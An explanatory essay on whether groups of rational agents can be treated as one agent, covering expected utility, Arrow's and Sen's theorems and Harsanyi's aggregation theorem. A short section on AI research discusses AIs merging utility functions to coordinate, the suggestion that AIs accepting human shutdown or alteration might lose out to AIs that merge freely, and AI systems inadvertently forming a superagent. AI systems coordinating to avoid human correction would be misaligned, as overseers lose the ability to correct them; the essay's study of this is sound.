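# When a group of rational agents can be modelled as a single agent, and why their utility functions alone do not settle it

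## What does it mean to treat a group of agents as one agent?

People often speak of a group as if it were a single agent. They say that a company pursues a strategy, a country wants access to the sea, or a family decides to leave the city. These descriptions replace the individuals' own goals with a single goal. Economists and philosophers have long asked when that is correct. AI researchers now ask this too, because AI systems may one day combine far more tightly than people can. A group described as one agent with its own goals and choices is a *superagent*, and the agents in it are its *members*.

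Take a very small case. Alice and Bob must jointly choose one of three options, X, Y or Z. Their *utilities*, numbers that are higher the more a person wants an option, are these:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Alice wants X most, Bob wants Z most, and each ranks Y second. Treating the pair as one agent means adding a third row to the table of their utilities, with numbers for the pair. What belongs in that row depends on what Alice's and Bob's numbers mean.

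### What the numbers mean

The theory behind utility functions concerns *lotteries*. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Z. An outcome that is certain also counts as a lottery. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified four axioms that an agent's preferences among lotteries must satisfy for a utility function of this kind to represent them.

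Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Continuity means that if the agent ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This excludes any outcome so terrible that the agent would refuse any chance of it, however tiny, in exchange for a small gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite the tiny risk of death, even though many of them think death is too terrible to risk for ten dollars.

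Suppose Alice prefers X to Y and is offered two gambles on a coin flip. Both yield Z on heads, but on tails one yields X and the other yields Y. Under the independence axiom, Alice must prefer the gamble with X, since the two differ in nothing else. In general, mixing the same third lottery into two options, with the same probability, must not change which of them the agent prefers. Much of the dispute about groups is about this axiom.

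Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a *utility function* u, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, that makes the agent an *expected utility maximiser*. Such an agent values a lottery at

EU = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

where outcome O₁ has probability p₁ and so on, and it always prefers the lottery with the higher total. (Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a fifth axiom, by which the agent cares only about the final probabilities and ignores how many stages of chance produced them. Other presentations treat this as a technical assumption.)

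The same reasoning gives a way to measure utility. We can fix two points on Alice's scale arbitrarily, say 0 for Z and 10 for X, then find the lottery between X and Z that she considers exactly as good as Y. If that lottery gives X with probability 0.6, then Y must have utility 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Similarly, Bob's 5 for Y means that he is indifferent between Y and a lottery with a 62.5% chance of Z and a 37.5% chance of X. Alice's and Bob's choices therefore determine the 6 and the 5 once the end points are set, but only the order of the end points themselves reflects choices, since their values were picked arbitrarily.

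Schwarz compares this with thermometers. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales put zero in different places and use different units, so 10°C is 50°F and 20°C is 68°F. The temperature doubles in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so "twice as warm" has no meaning without a specified scale. If we treat Alice's utilities of 10, 6 and 0 as degrees Celsius and convert them to Fahrenheit, they become 50, 42.8 and 32. Y still lies 60% of the way from Z to X, and Alice still makes the same choices among lotteries. This conversion is a *positive affine transformation*, which multiplies a utility function by a positive number and adds a constant (u′ = a·u + b, with a > 0). Every such transformation of Alice's function represents Alice's preferences equally well, and no other function represents them by way of expected utility. Mathematicians therefore call the function unique up to positive affine transformation.

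Each person's scale has this freedom separately. The lottery test compares Alice's outcomes with each other and Bob's with each other, but never Alice's with Bob's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article, two people might rank all lotteries the same way even though the top option is a dream come true for one and merely "the best of a bad lot" for the other. Their choices would never reveal the difference. So Alice's 10 for X and Bob's 8 for Z do not show that Alice has more at stake, and their sum depends on the units chosen for each scale. Comparing one member's gain or level of utility with another's is called an *interpersonal comparison*, and it requires information from outside the two utility functions.

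### What the pair can settle without comparisons

Some options are bad for the pair however we scale their utilities, because another option would make one member better off without making the other worse off. An outcome with no such alternative is *Pareto optimal*. X, Y and Z are all Pareto optimal. Every alternative to X gives Alice less, and every alternative to Z gives Bob less. Moving from Y to X makes Bob worse off, and moving from Y to Z makes Alice worse off.

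Lotteries are alternatives too, and not all of them qualify. A fair coin toss between X and Z gives Alice an expected utility of 5 and Bob an expected utility of 4. Y gives them 6 and 5, so both prefer Y to the coin toss. Any lottery with some chance of X and some chance of Z also fails to qualify, because moving an equal amount of probability from each to Y makes both members better off.

The remaining lotteries are the mixtures of X with Y and the mixtures of Y with Z. On a graph with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis, they form two straight segments, one from (10, 0) to (6, 5) and the other from (6, 5) to (0, 8). Together, these segments are the *Pareto frontier*, the set of all Pareto-optimal combinations of the members' expected utilities. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten stretches the frontier vertically, but the same lotteries lie on it,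 so we can find it without interpersonal comparisons of utility.

It also leaves a lot undecided. The frontier includes both X, the worst possible outcome for Bob, and Z, the worst possible outcome for Alice. Any move along the frontier helps one of them and hurts the other.

### Prediction, agreement and rationality

Someone who asks whether Alice and Bob form one agent may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

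The question may be about prediction. Suppose an observer sees the pair pick Y many times and turn down a coin toss between X and Z, and finds that "the pair wants Y" predicts the next choice well. For that observer the pair is one agent, whatever goes on between the two of them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took this view of minds in general in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he held that a thing counts as having beliefs and desires only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour.

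*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) applies a similar standard to groups. On its definition, a group is a collective agent if an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming that the members' combined actions rationally pursue some goal. This is less demanding than the notion most earlier philosophers of collective action used, which often required members to take account of one another's mental states. The group needs neither a leader nor a shared objective, and the paper's examples include a jazz ensemble, a school of fish avoiding a predator, and a market whose buyers and sellers want opposite things. However, the prediction must rule out some possible behaviour. An agent indifferent to everything is consistent with any behaviour, so modelling a group as such an agent predicts nothing, and a formal test has to exclude these cases.

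A group can be modelled as one agent without its members' consent. Alice and Bob might pick Y every time because a parent makes them. Whether they would *agree* to become one agent is a separate question that depends on what each would get otherwise. If Alice can secure X without Bob, Alice has no reason to agree to a joint goal that leads to Y. An agreement also needs some way to hold the members to it.

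We can also ask whether a group *ought* to satisfy the axioms of individual rationality. The standard argument that a single person should is the money pump. An agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps it has what it started with, minus three pence. (An agent who foresees the scheme can escape this version, as Schwarz explains in *Risk*, a later chapter of the textbook, but a redesigned sequence of offers exploits that agent too.) A group with circular preferences would waste its members' money in the same way, so the argument seems to apply to groups too.

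Independence is harder to defend, even for one person. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so holding both preferences violates the axiom. The French economist Maurice Allais introduced this puzzle in the early 1950s, and decision theorists still disagree about whether such people are making a mistake.

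A choice that affects several people also raises the question of fairness. Schwarz discusses Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a fair coin than simply give the treat to either child. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", no utilities can produce that preference, because a coin toss never has a higher expected utility than the better of its two prizes. Schwarz thinks it would be absurd to call the mother irrational. A group that divides things among its own members may well have the same preference, in which case it is not obvious that the group should satisfy the axioms.

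### How the question reached AI research

An early statement of the problem for AI is *trade or merge?*, a short message that the programmer Wei Dai (2008) sent to the SL4 mailing list. It begins with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has information the other lacks. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run an organisation do not fully share its owners' aims.

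Dai argued that two AIs face the same choice, but that merging may suit them much better. They could build a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their two utility functions, and give it all their information and assets. The new AI would have exactly the goals it was built to have, so there would be no lasting agency costs. The original AIs would need to check it only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Any society of AIs might therefore voluntarily merge into a single agent. AIs that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves might each adopt the combined utility function instead, with a trusted third party to verify the change. Dai saw that this second route could stop once only two blocs were left, since there would be no third party to verify the change.

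In the message, Dai did not explain how the two AIs would agree on the weights, which is the hardest thing for them to agree on. Choosing "equal weights" does not solve the problem by itself, because each AI's unit of utility is arbitrary.

Less than two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) raised a different difficulty. Two AIs that are rational under standard decision theory may be unwilling to merge into a third that is also rational in that sense, yet both be willing to merge into one that is not. Dai therefore concluded that the definition of rationality needed to be wider.

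In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai later considered what easy merging might mean for humans. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge their utility functions would not need law among themselves. An AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it might also lose out to AIs that can merge freely, because it seemingly could not merge with one that lacks this feature. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a superagent with goals that none of them has individually.

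In 2022 Jan Kulveit and colleagues announced the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague. They complained that nearly all of game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two firms or two states, and called for a "vertical game theory" of the relation between a superagent and its members. Kulveit's working definition of an agent draws on Dennett, who said we can predict a system from the laws of physics, from its design, or from beliefs and desires, and called the last of these the *intentional stance*. In AXRP's podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit explained that an agent is a system whose description in the intentional stance is short and efficient. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" replaces a very long physical description. A group is of interest here when such a description works on two levels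 at once, as when it fits both the employee and the company.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit (2024) sets out what a good theory of agents made up of other agents would need. It must treat the group and its members as the same type of mathematical object. A formalism in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails this test, because a contract is not an agent and cannot be a member of a larger group. The theory must also be expressive enough for real situations, including conflict between a group and its members, and its objects must represent something like goals and beliefs. Kulveit finds no existing theory that meets all these requirements. Social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences combine into collective ones, describes only how members affect the group, and cannot easily express a corporation's wish for more loyal employees. A market and its traders do affect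 each other, but only through a narrow range of interactions. *Aligning what?*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that five to ten full-time researchers work on this and related problems.

A group that maximises expected utility meets the first of Kulveit's demands, since it has a utility function, as each member does. It is more doubtful whether utility functions are expressive enough. Kulveit gives the example of a cult whose members have lost some of their agency to the group. An outsider can reasonably model them as slightly robotic people who carry out the group's strategy, yet when asked, they approve of what they are doing. Their utility functions have come to match the cult's, so comparing them would reveal nothing wrong.

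## Why can the members' utility functions not simply be added?

Tripling a utility function changes none of the preferences it represents, but it can change which option wins when we add the members' utilities. If we fill in the pair's row of the table by adding the two numbers above it, X scores 10, Y scores 11 and Z scores 8, so the pair should choose Y. If we first triple Bob's numbers to 0, 15 and 24, Z wins. If we triple Alice's instead, X wins.

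| Sum of utilities | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10 | 11 | 8 | Y |
| Bob's numbers tripled | 10 | 21 | 24 | Z |
| Alice's numbers tripled | 30 | 23 | 8 | X |

The three rows differ only in their units, yet changing the units can put any of the three options on top. If we multiply Bob's numbers by k, the sums are 10 for X, 6 + 5k for Y and 8k for Z. X has the highest sum when k is below 0.8, Y when k is between 0.8 and 2, and Z when k is above 2. The two utility functions do not determine what k should be.

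Pivato (2007) concludes in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* that choosing the highest sum is, strictly speaking, not a well-defined rule within von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. It is also easy to abuse, since bargainers can pull the result in their favor just by declaring larger numbers. For this reason John Nash and later bargaining theorists insisted on *affine invariance*, which means that the group's choice must stay the same when any member's utility function is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added to it.

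Adding a constant to all of Bob's numbers raises all three sums equally, so it doesn't change which option has the highest sum. But constants can change what other rules select. Suppose the pair picks the option whose lower number is highest. That is Y, where the lower number is 5, compared with 0 for X and Z. If we add 20 to all of Bob's numbers, Alice has the lower number for every option, so the rule selects X, her favourite. If we instead add 10 to all of Alice's numbers, Bob has the lower number for every option, and the rule selects Z. This egalitarian rule therefore depends on the arbitrary choice of zero points, just as the sum depends on the choice of units.

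### What survives a change of scale

Ratios of utility differences within one member are the same on every scale, so they are facts about that member's preferences. On every scale for Alice's utility, Y lies 60% of the way from Z to X, so her gains from moving from Y to X and from Z to Y are always in the ratio 2 to 3. The added constant cancels when we subtract one utility from another, and the multiplier cancels when we divide one difference by another.

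The cancellation fails when we compare different members' utilities. When the pair moves from X to Y, Bob gains 5 and Alice loses 4, which seems to favour the move. But if we triple Alice's numbers, she loses 12, more than Bob gains. Comparisons of level are just as unreliable. At Y, Alice has 6 and Bob has 5, but adding 2 to Bob's numbers reverses the order.

This depends on transforming each member's function *separately*. If we triple both functions, every sum triples and Y still has the highest. If we also add the same constant to both, Alice's utility at Y is still higher than Bob's. Similarly, converting two people's heights from centimetres to inches doesn't change who is taller, but converting only one makes the comparison meaningless. Requiring invariance under separate transformations therefore assumes that the members' scales have no common unit or zero. That may be right, but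 it is a substantive assumption about what we know.

The surviving ratios may not measure strength of feeling. Alice's step from Z to Y counts for one and a half times as much utility as her step from Y to X, but it may not matter to her one and a half times as much. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, recalls that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned against this inference as early as 1957. The ratios come from choices among gambles, so they might reflect Alice's attitude to risk as much as the strength of her desires. The economist John Harsanyi disagreed, holding that the procedure is meant to find out how much importance a person gives to each alternative. Mongin thinks that no logical argument shows the ratios measure strength of feeling, and that the experimental evidence mostly goes against Harsanyi. If Mongin is right, even a common unit for these utilities would not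 guarantee that we were comparing how much people care.

### Sen's version of Arrow's theorem

Replacing addition with a more sophisticated rule does not solve the problem, at least within a very general class of rules. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that no acceptable rule in this class can use the ratios within each utility function and still respect affine invariance.

Sen was extending a famous result by Kenneth Arrow, published in 1951. Arrow had considered rules that take in each member's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group. Sen let the rule take in whole utility functions instead, so that it had more to work with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists the conditions:

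- The rule works for every possible combination of utility functions (*universal domain*).
- The group's ranking is always complete and transitive (*ordering*).
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group (*weak Pareto*).
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on the members' utilities for those two options (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
- There is no *dictator*, a member whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.

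Despite its name, the independence condition in this list differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Their axiom concerns how one agent ranks mixtures of lotteries, whereas Arrow's condition restricts which of the members' utilities a rule can depend on.

Sen showed that with three or more options, no rule satisfies all five conditions together with affine invariance. The extra information in the utility functions therefore does not help.

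Such a rule can use only four numbers to rank X against Y, Alice's 10 and 6 and Bob's 0 and 5. But affine invariance lets us replace each person's two numbers with any other two in the same order. If p > q and p′ > q′, then exactly one positive affine transformation turns p into p′ and q into q′. It multiplies by a = (p′ − q′)/(p − q) and then adds b = p′ − a·p.

For example, we can multiply Alice's numbers by 25 and subtract 150, which turns her 10 and 6 into 100 and 0. We can divide Bob's numbers by 5, which turns his 0 and 5 into 0 and 1. The rule must still rank X and Y as it did before, even though Alice now seems to care a hundred times as much as Bob. Other transformations would make Bob seem to care a hundred times as much as Alice, and the ranking would still have to be the same. The rule can therefore use only who prefers which option, which means it is combining rankings and Arrow's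 theorem applies.

Comparison with a third option, Z, would preserve some information about intensity. The transformation that turns Alice's 10 and 6 into 100 and 0 also turns her 0 for Z into −150, so the differences between successive utilities are still in the ratio 2 to 3. But the independence condition forbids using Z to rank X and Y. Both requirements are needed to eliminate information about intensity, since affine invariance alone preserves these ratios.

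To complete Arrow's argument for two members, suppose that Alice prefers X to Y, Bob prefers Y to X, and the rule puts X above Y. It must then do so whenever they disagree in this way. Now suppose Alice ranks the options X, Y, Z from best to worst, while Bob ranks them Y, Z, X. The group puts X above Y by the rule, and Y above Z because both members do. By transitivity it puts X above Z, although Bob prefers Z. So Alice also gets her way whenever she prefers X to Z and Bob disagrees. Similar steps with other rankings extend this to every pair of options, which makes Alice the dictator.

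If the rule had put Y first at the start, the same reasoning would have made Bob the dictator. Declaring a tie between X and Y does not help. The group would still put Y above Z, and therefore X above Z. Alice would then get her way on that pair again, and so on every other pair, including X and Y, which contradicts the tie.

The word "dictator" can be misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes a committee of three in which one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. Zelig is always in the majority, so he meets the definition of a dictator even though he has no real influence. He meets it only because so few combinations of preferences can arise. Under universal domain every combination can arise, however much the members disagree, and the dictator prevails in each.

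### Lotteries and single cases

Sen's theorem allows the utilities of the options to be any numbers. Expected utility maximisers are more restricted, because Alice's utility for a coin toss between X and Z has to lie halfway between her utilities for X and Z. A rule therefore has fewer combinations of utilities to handle, and in other settings such restrictions do allow a rule to satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that they would not do so here, even if the group's preferences were also expressed by a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved the conjecture using an additional continuity axiom, and showed that without this axiom it is false.

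Mongin's version does not assume continuity. It applies the condition on irrelevant alternatives to every pair of lotteries and uses a stronger Pareto condition, by which the group prefers an option if at least one member does and nobody prefers the alternative. Any rule that satisfies these conditions and affine invariance has a dictator. Three outcomes are enough to prove this if no lottery over two of them can replace the third. Mongin assumes only that the group's ranking is complete and transitive, not that the group maximises expected utility, so relaxing the independence axiom for the group would not solve the problem.

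Alice and Bob might still object that they have only one pair of utility functions to combine, so they need not care how a rule would treat other pairs. Samuelson raised this objection against Arrow. He argued that a group needs a ranking only for the preferences it actually has, so the condition on irrelevant alternatives, which relates the group's rankings under different sets of preferences, does not apply.

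The objection has some force. If Alice and Bob agree to add their numbers exactly as they stand in the table, they get a complete and transitive ranking without a dictator, and no theorem stands in their way. But what they have agreed on is a particular pair of scales. Should someone later rewrite Bob's function in units a third as large, they would have to divide his weight by three to keep the same ranking. The agreement supplies the comparison that the utility functions lack. (Harsanyi's theorem, which also concerns a single set of utility functions, likewise leaves the choice of weights open.)

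### What each kind of comparison permits

In *On Weights and Measures*, Sen (1977) explains that conditions of this sort work by ruling out certain kinds of information. Arrow's framework rules out a great deal. The encyclopedia's article on Arrow gives the example of taking a little money from rich Peter and giving it to poor Paul. Paul likes the idea and Peter does not, and the same would be true if Peter were poor and Paul rich. So anyone who favours the transfer only when Paul is the poor one must be using information other than the two men's preferences about it.

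Sen specifies which changes to the utility functions preserve the relevant information, then requires the group's ranking to stay the same under those changes. When fewer changes are permitted, the rule can use more of the information in the utility functions. In the table, uᵢ is member i's utility function, and an increasing transformation is any change to the numbers that keeps their order. Utilities are *cardinal* if they fix the ratios of differences as well as the order, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's do.

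| What we assume | Changes that lose no information | What we can compare across members | Rules this permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | A separate increasing transformation for each member | Nothing | Only dictatorial ones |
| Cardinal utilities without comparison | aᵢ·uᵢ + bᵢ | Nothing | Only dictatorial ones |
| Comparable levels | The same increasing transformation for everyone | Who is better off | Maximin |
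| Comparable units | a·uᵢ + bᵢ | Gains and losses | The sum of utilities |
| A fixed zero | A separate increasing transformation for each member that keeps zero at zero | Who is above or below zero | Head count |
| Comparable levels and units | a·uᵢ + b | Levels, gains and losses | Maximin and the sum |
| Comparable levels and units with a fixed zero | a·uᵢ | All of these | A sum that favours the worse off |

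*Maximin* ranks options by the utility of the worst-off member. This egalitarian rule failed above when we shifted Bob's numbers but not Alice's. If their utility levels are comparable, we can no longer shift one without the other, so the rule works, even without cardinal utilities. The sum requires a common unit but not a common zero, so we can still add a different constant to each member's utilities without changing the ranking.

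The head count ranks options by how few members they leave below zero, much as a simple poverty measure counts the people below a line. The ranking of one member, chosen in advance, breaks ties. The rule is crude, and the encyclopedia's article on social choice describes it as less compelling than maximin or the sum, but it satisfies all of Arrow's conditions while using very little information.

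The rule in the bottom row, which philosophers call prioritarian, adds up the square roots of the utilities, or some similar function of them, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. This rule requires a meaningful zero, because adding the same number to everyone's utilities can change which option wins. Suppose one option gives two members 9 and 0, and another gives them 4 and 2. The square roots add up to 3 and about 3.4, so the more equal option wins. If we add 16 to all four utilities, the totals become 9 and about 8.7, and the less equal option wins.

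If both levels and units are comparable, a theorem that Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 narrows the choice of rule considerably. They added a few conditions to Arrow's, among them that the rule should treat members alike and that the person who will be best off in any case should not always get their way. The only rules left are versions of the sum and *leximin*, which is maximin with ties broken by the second-worst-off member, then the third, and so on. The group still has to choose between maximising the total and putting the worst off first.

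### Ways out

The most direct response is to compare the members' utilities. How hard this is depends on what the numbers measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons are difficult to justify if welfare is a feeling that only the person having it can observe. They are easier if welfare consists in having certain resources, which other people can check. Addition requires only a common unit. Mongin describes comparable units as a borderline, because if each member's utilities can be rescaled by a separate multiplier, only dictatorial rules satisfy the usual conditions.

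Another response is to let other options count when the group ranks a pair. Arrow defended the ban on this partly by arguing that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. Gerry Mackie's reply, described in the article on Arrow's theorem, uses the 2000 American presidential election. It seems right that a comparison of George W. Bush and Al Gore should ignore what voters think of Abraham Lincoln. But Arrow's condition also excludes what they think of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whose support was as easy to observe as anyone's. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that the condition was a mistake from the start, and blames the influence of logical positivism on economists. According to this philosophy, a statement is meaningful only if it can be tested logically or empirically.

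Pearce gives an example of five children in a kindergarten. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer x. If we look only at preferences between x and y, we cannot tell that the four would give up almost nothing under y.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) adds four imaginary options, in each of which a different one of those children dies and the rest get 1,001 toys. Each child's utility function then shows that one toy is trivial compared with survival. This uses only ratios of utility differences within each member's function, so it respects affine invariance. But it does not quite avoid interpersonal comparison, because to conclude that y is better, we still have to treat death as about equally bad for each child. That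 is easy to accept for children and their lives, but it is less obvious that Alice's best option is as good for her as Bob's is for him.

Peitler and Schlag consider two ways of relaxing Arrow's framework. One lets preferences about unavailable options matter, and the other lets the group's ranking vary with the set of available options. Given their other conditions, both lead to a sum of normalised utilities, in which each member's worst option counts as 0 and best as 1. The first approach takes the worst and best from all possible options, while the second takes them only from those available.

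If each member's utility is scaled between their worst and best available options, removing one option can change how the others rank. With Z available, moving from X to Y loses Alice 40% of the distance between her worst and best options and gains Bob 62.5% of his, so the pair prefers Y. Without Z, Alice loses the whole distance and Bob gains the whole distance, so X and Y tie. A member can also exploit such rules by misreporting preferences about a third option, and some theorists defend Arrow's condition for that reason.

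The pair could also measure their utilities from a reference point, such as the disagreement point, which is what each member gets if there is no agreement. This gives each scale a zero that isn't arbitrary. The members' units can still differ, so they still can't use a rule that adds gains, but some bargaining rules don't depend on the units.

Finally, the group could accept a ranking with gaps. If it doesn't compare its members' utilities at all, it cannot rank X, Y and Z, since all three are Pareto optimal. Sen pointed out that most earlier writers had assumed either full comparability or none, and *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) examined what lies between. Even a rough comparison can be enough to make a choice. Suppose Alice and Bob agree only that one of his units counts for between 1 and 1.5 times as much as one of hers. Y has the highest sum for every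 k in this range, so they can choose Y without agreeing on an exact rate.

If they can agree only that k lies between 1 and 3, Y still beats X, but whether Y beats Z depends on whether k is above or below 2. The pair's ranking then violates the completeness axiom, so no single utility function represents it, and Alice and Bob need some other way to choose between Y and Z.

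## What does Harsanyi's theorem show about a group that maximises expected utility?

Suppose Alice and Bob want a complete ranking of all lotteries over their options, and want it to satisfy the same axioms as their own preferences. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that if the pair also respects unanimity, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem has three premises:

- Each member's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
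- The group's preferences among the same lotteries satisfy them too.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group (*Pareto indifference*).

Since everyone ranks the same lotteries, the premises also assume that the members agree on the probabilities. The conclusion is that for any utility functions u₁, …, uₙ representing the members, and any function u representing the group, there are numbers w₁, …, wₙ and c such that

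u = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + … + wₙ·uₙ + c

The constant c affects no choice. The multipliers w₁, …, wₙ are the group's *welfare weights*.

### Where the addition comes from

None of the premises involves adding utilities, but a fourth option, W, shows how a sum emerges from them. Alice values W at 5 and Bob values it at 4. The example needs W because Alice and Bob are never both indifferent between two different lotteries over X, Y and Z alone, so Pareto indifference has no effect there. A fair coin toss between X and Z also gives Alice an expected utility of 5 and Bob 4. Both are therefore indifferent between W and the toss, and by Pareto indifference the pair must be too. Because the pair maximises expected utility, it values the toss halfway between X and Z. If it gives X a utility of 10 and Z a utility of 8, it must give W a utility of 9.

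The general proof uses the same two steps. First, if two lotteries both give Alice an expected utility of a and Bob an expected utility of b, each person is indifferent between them, and so is the pair. The pair's expected utility therefore depends only on a and b, and we can write it as F(a, b).

Second, we can mix any two lotteries, for example with a 30% chance of the first and a 70% chance of the second. On the graph of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, this mixture lies 70% of the way along the line from the first lottery to the second. Because the group maximises expected utility, its expected utility for the mixture also lies 70% of the way from its value for the first lottery to its value for the second. The same holds for every pair of lotteries and every probability. If we draw F as a height above the graph, the surface is straight above every line, so it must be a plane, possibly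 tilted. The equation of a plane is F(a, b) = w₁·a + w₂·b + c, where the weights w₁ and w₂ are the slopes in Alice's and Bob's directions. Larger groups need more dimensions, but the argument is the same.

The proof in Hänni (2023), *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, shows why the group cannot have goals that are unconnected to its members' goals. With finitely many outcomes, a utility function is a list of numbers. Suppose the group's list is not a weighted sum of the members' lists plus a constant. Subtracting the closest such sum leaves a remainder that describes a way of shifting probability between outcomes that changes the group's expected utility but no member's. In our example, the shift takes probability from W and divides it equally between X and Z. Under Pareto indifference, the group must be indifferent to such a shift, so the remainder must be zero. Hänni doubts that this restriction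 suits every group, and suggests that a human mind made up of smaller agents might well have preferences that it holds on behalf of none of them.

Another consequence appears in the proof in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025). Suppose two people each have a 50% chance of a prize. In one lottery they win or lose together, and in the other exactly one of them wins. Each person's chances are the same in both, so if each cares only about their own prize, both people are indifferent between the lotteries and the group must be too. The group can't prefer the lottery in which they share the same fate, which is one reason people who value equality resist the theorem.

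### When the group departs slightly from unanimity

A real group may have some small preference that its members don't share. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that Harsanyi's conclusion still approximately holds. Suppose that whenever every member ranks one lottery at least as high as another, the group's expected utility for the first is no more than ε below its expected utility for the second. Then the group's utility function lies within ε/2 of a weighted sum of the members' functions, with no negative weights.

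Suppose the pair assigns 10, 11 and 8 to X, Y and Z, matching the plain sum, but assigns W 10 instead of 9. The pair now prefers W to the coin toss by 1, although neither member does, so ε is 1. Adding 0.5 to the plain sum for every option gives 10.5, 11.5, 8.5 and 9.5. Each of these differs from the pair's number by 0.5, as the theorem predicts.

We have to judge ε against the range of the group's utilities, since multiplying the group's function by ten also multiplies ε by ten. If ε is as large as that range, the result is uninformative, because a sum that gives every member a weight of zero is already close enough. The result also allows departures only from unanimity, so the members and the group must still maximise expected utility exactly.

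### The sign of the weights

Pareto indifference is a weak condition. Hänni points out that a group whose utility function is minus the sum of its members' functions satisfies it, since such a group is indifferent whenever all its members are. Otherwise it works against them. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi used the indifference condition in 1955 but suggested in a footnote that one could add a stronger one. The stronger conditions restrict the signs of the weights:

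| If the members … | then the group … | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| are all indifferent between p and q | is indifferent | Any sign |
| all rank p at least as high as q | ranks p at least as high as q | Zero or positive |
| all rank p at least as high as q, and at least one prefers p | prefers p | Positive (if the indifference condition also holds) |

The second row follows from a geometric argument. If the group's list of utilities is not a weighted sum of the members' lists, with non-negative weights, then some shift of probability lowers the group's expected utility without lowering any member's, which the condition forbids.

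The weights are unique, once we have fixed all the utility functions, if no member's function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Suppose a mediator, Carol, joins Alice and Bob, and her utility for each option is the sum of theirs. A group that gives Alice and Bob a weight of 1 each and Carol a weight of 0 has the same utility function as a group that gives Carol a weight of 1 and the others 0, so nobody could tell from the group's preferences which weights it was using. In such cases the table shows which signs we can choose for the weights, since other weights may represent the same group.

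### Does the sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi presented the theorem as a justification of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Sen accepted the mathematics but called the result "primarily a representation theorem". The theorem shows that the group maximises a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which describe choices among lotteries. Nobody had shown that these utilities also measure how well a person's life goes.

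Suppose, for example, that each person's welfare is the square of their utility.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's welfare | 100 | 36 | 0 |
| Bob's welfare | 0 | 25 | 64 |
| Total welfare | 100 | 61 | 64 |
| Sum of utilities | 10 | 11 | 8 |

Alice and Bob are now each cautious about their own welfare: each maximises the expected square root of that welfare. If the pair adds their utilities, it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises and chooses Y, the option with the *least* total welfare. The pair is then following the prioritarian rule that adds up the square roots of people's welfare.

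The economist John Weymark added a related objection in 1991. The axioms concern how an agent ranks lotteries, and any increasing transformation of its expected utility represents that ranking equally well. If we represented Alice by the cube of her expected utility, for instance, the group's function would no longer be a linear sum of the members' functions, although nobody's preferences would have changed. Weymark therefore held that the linear form has no significance of its own.

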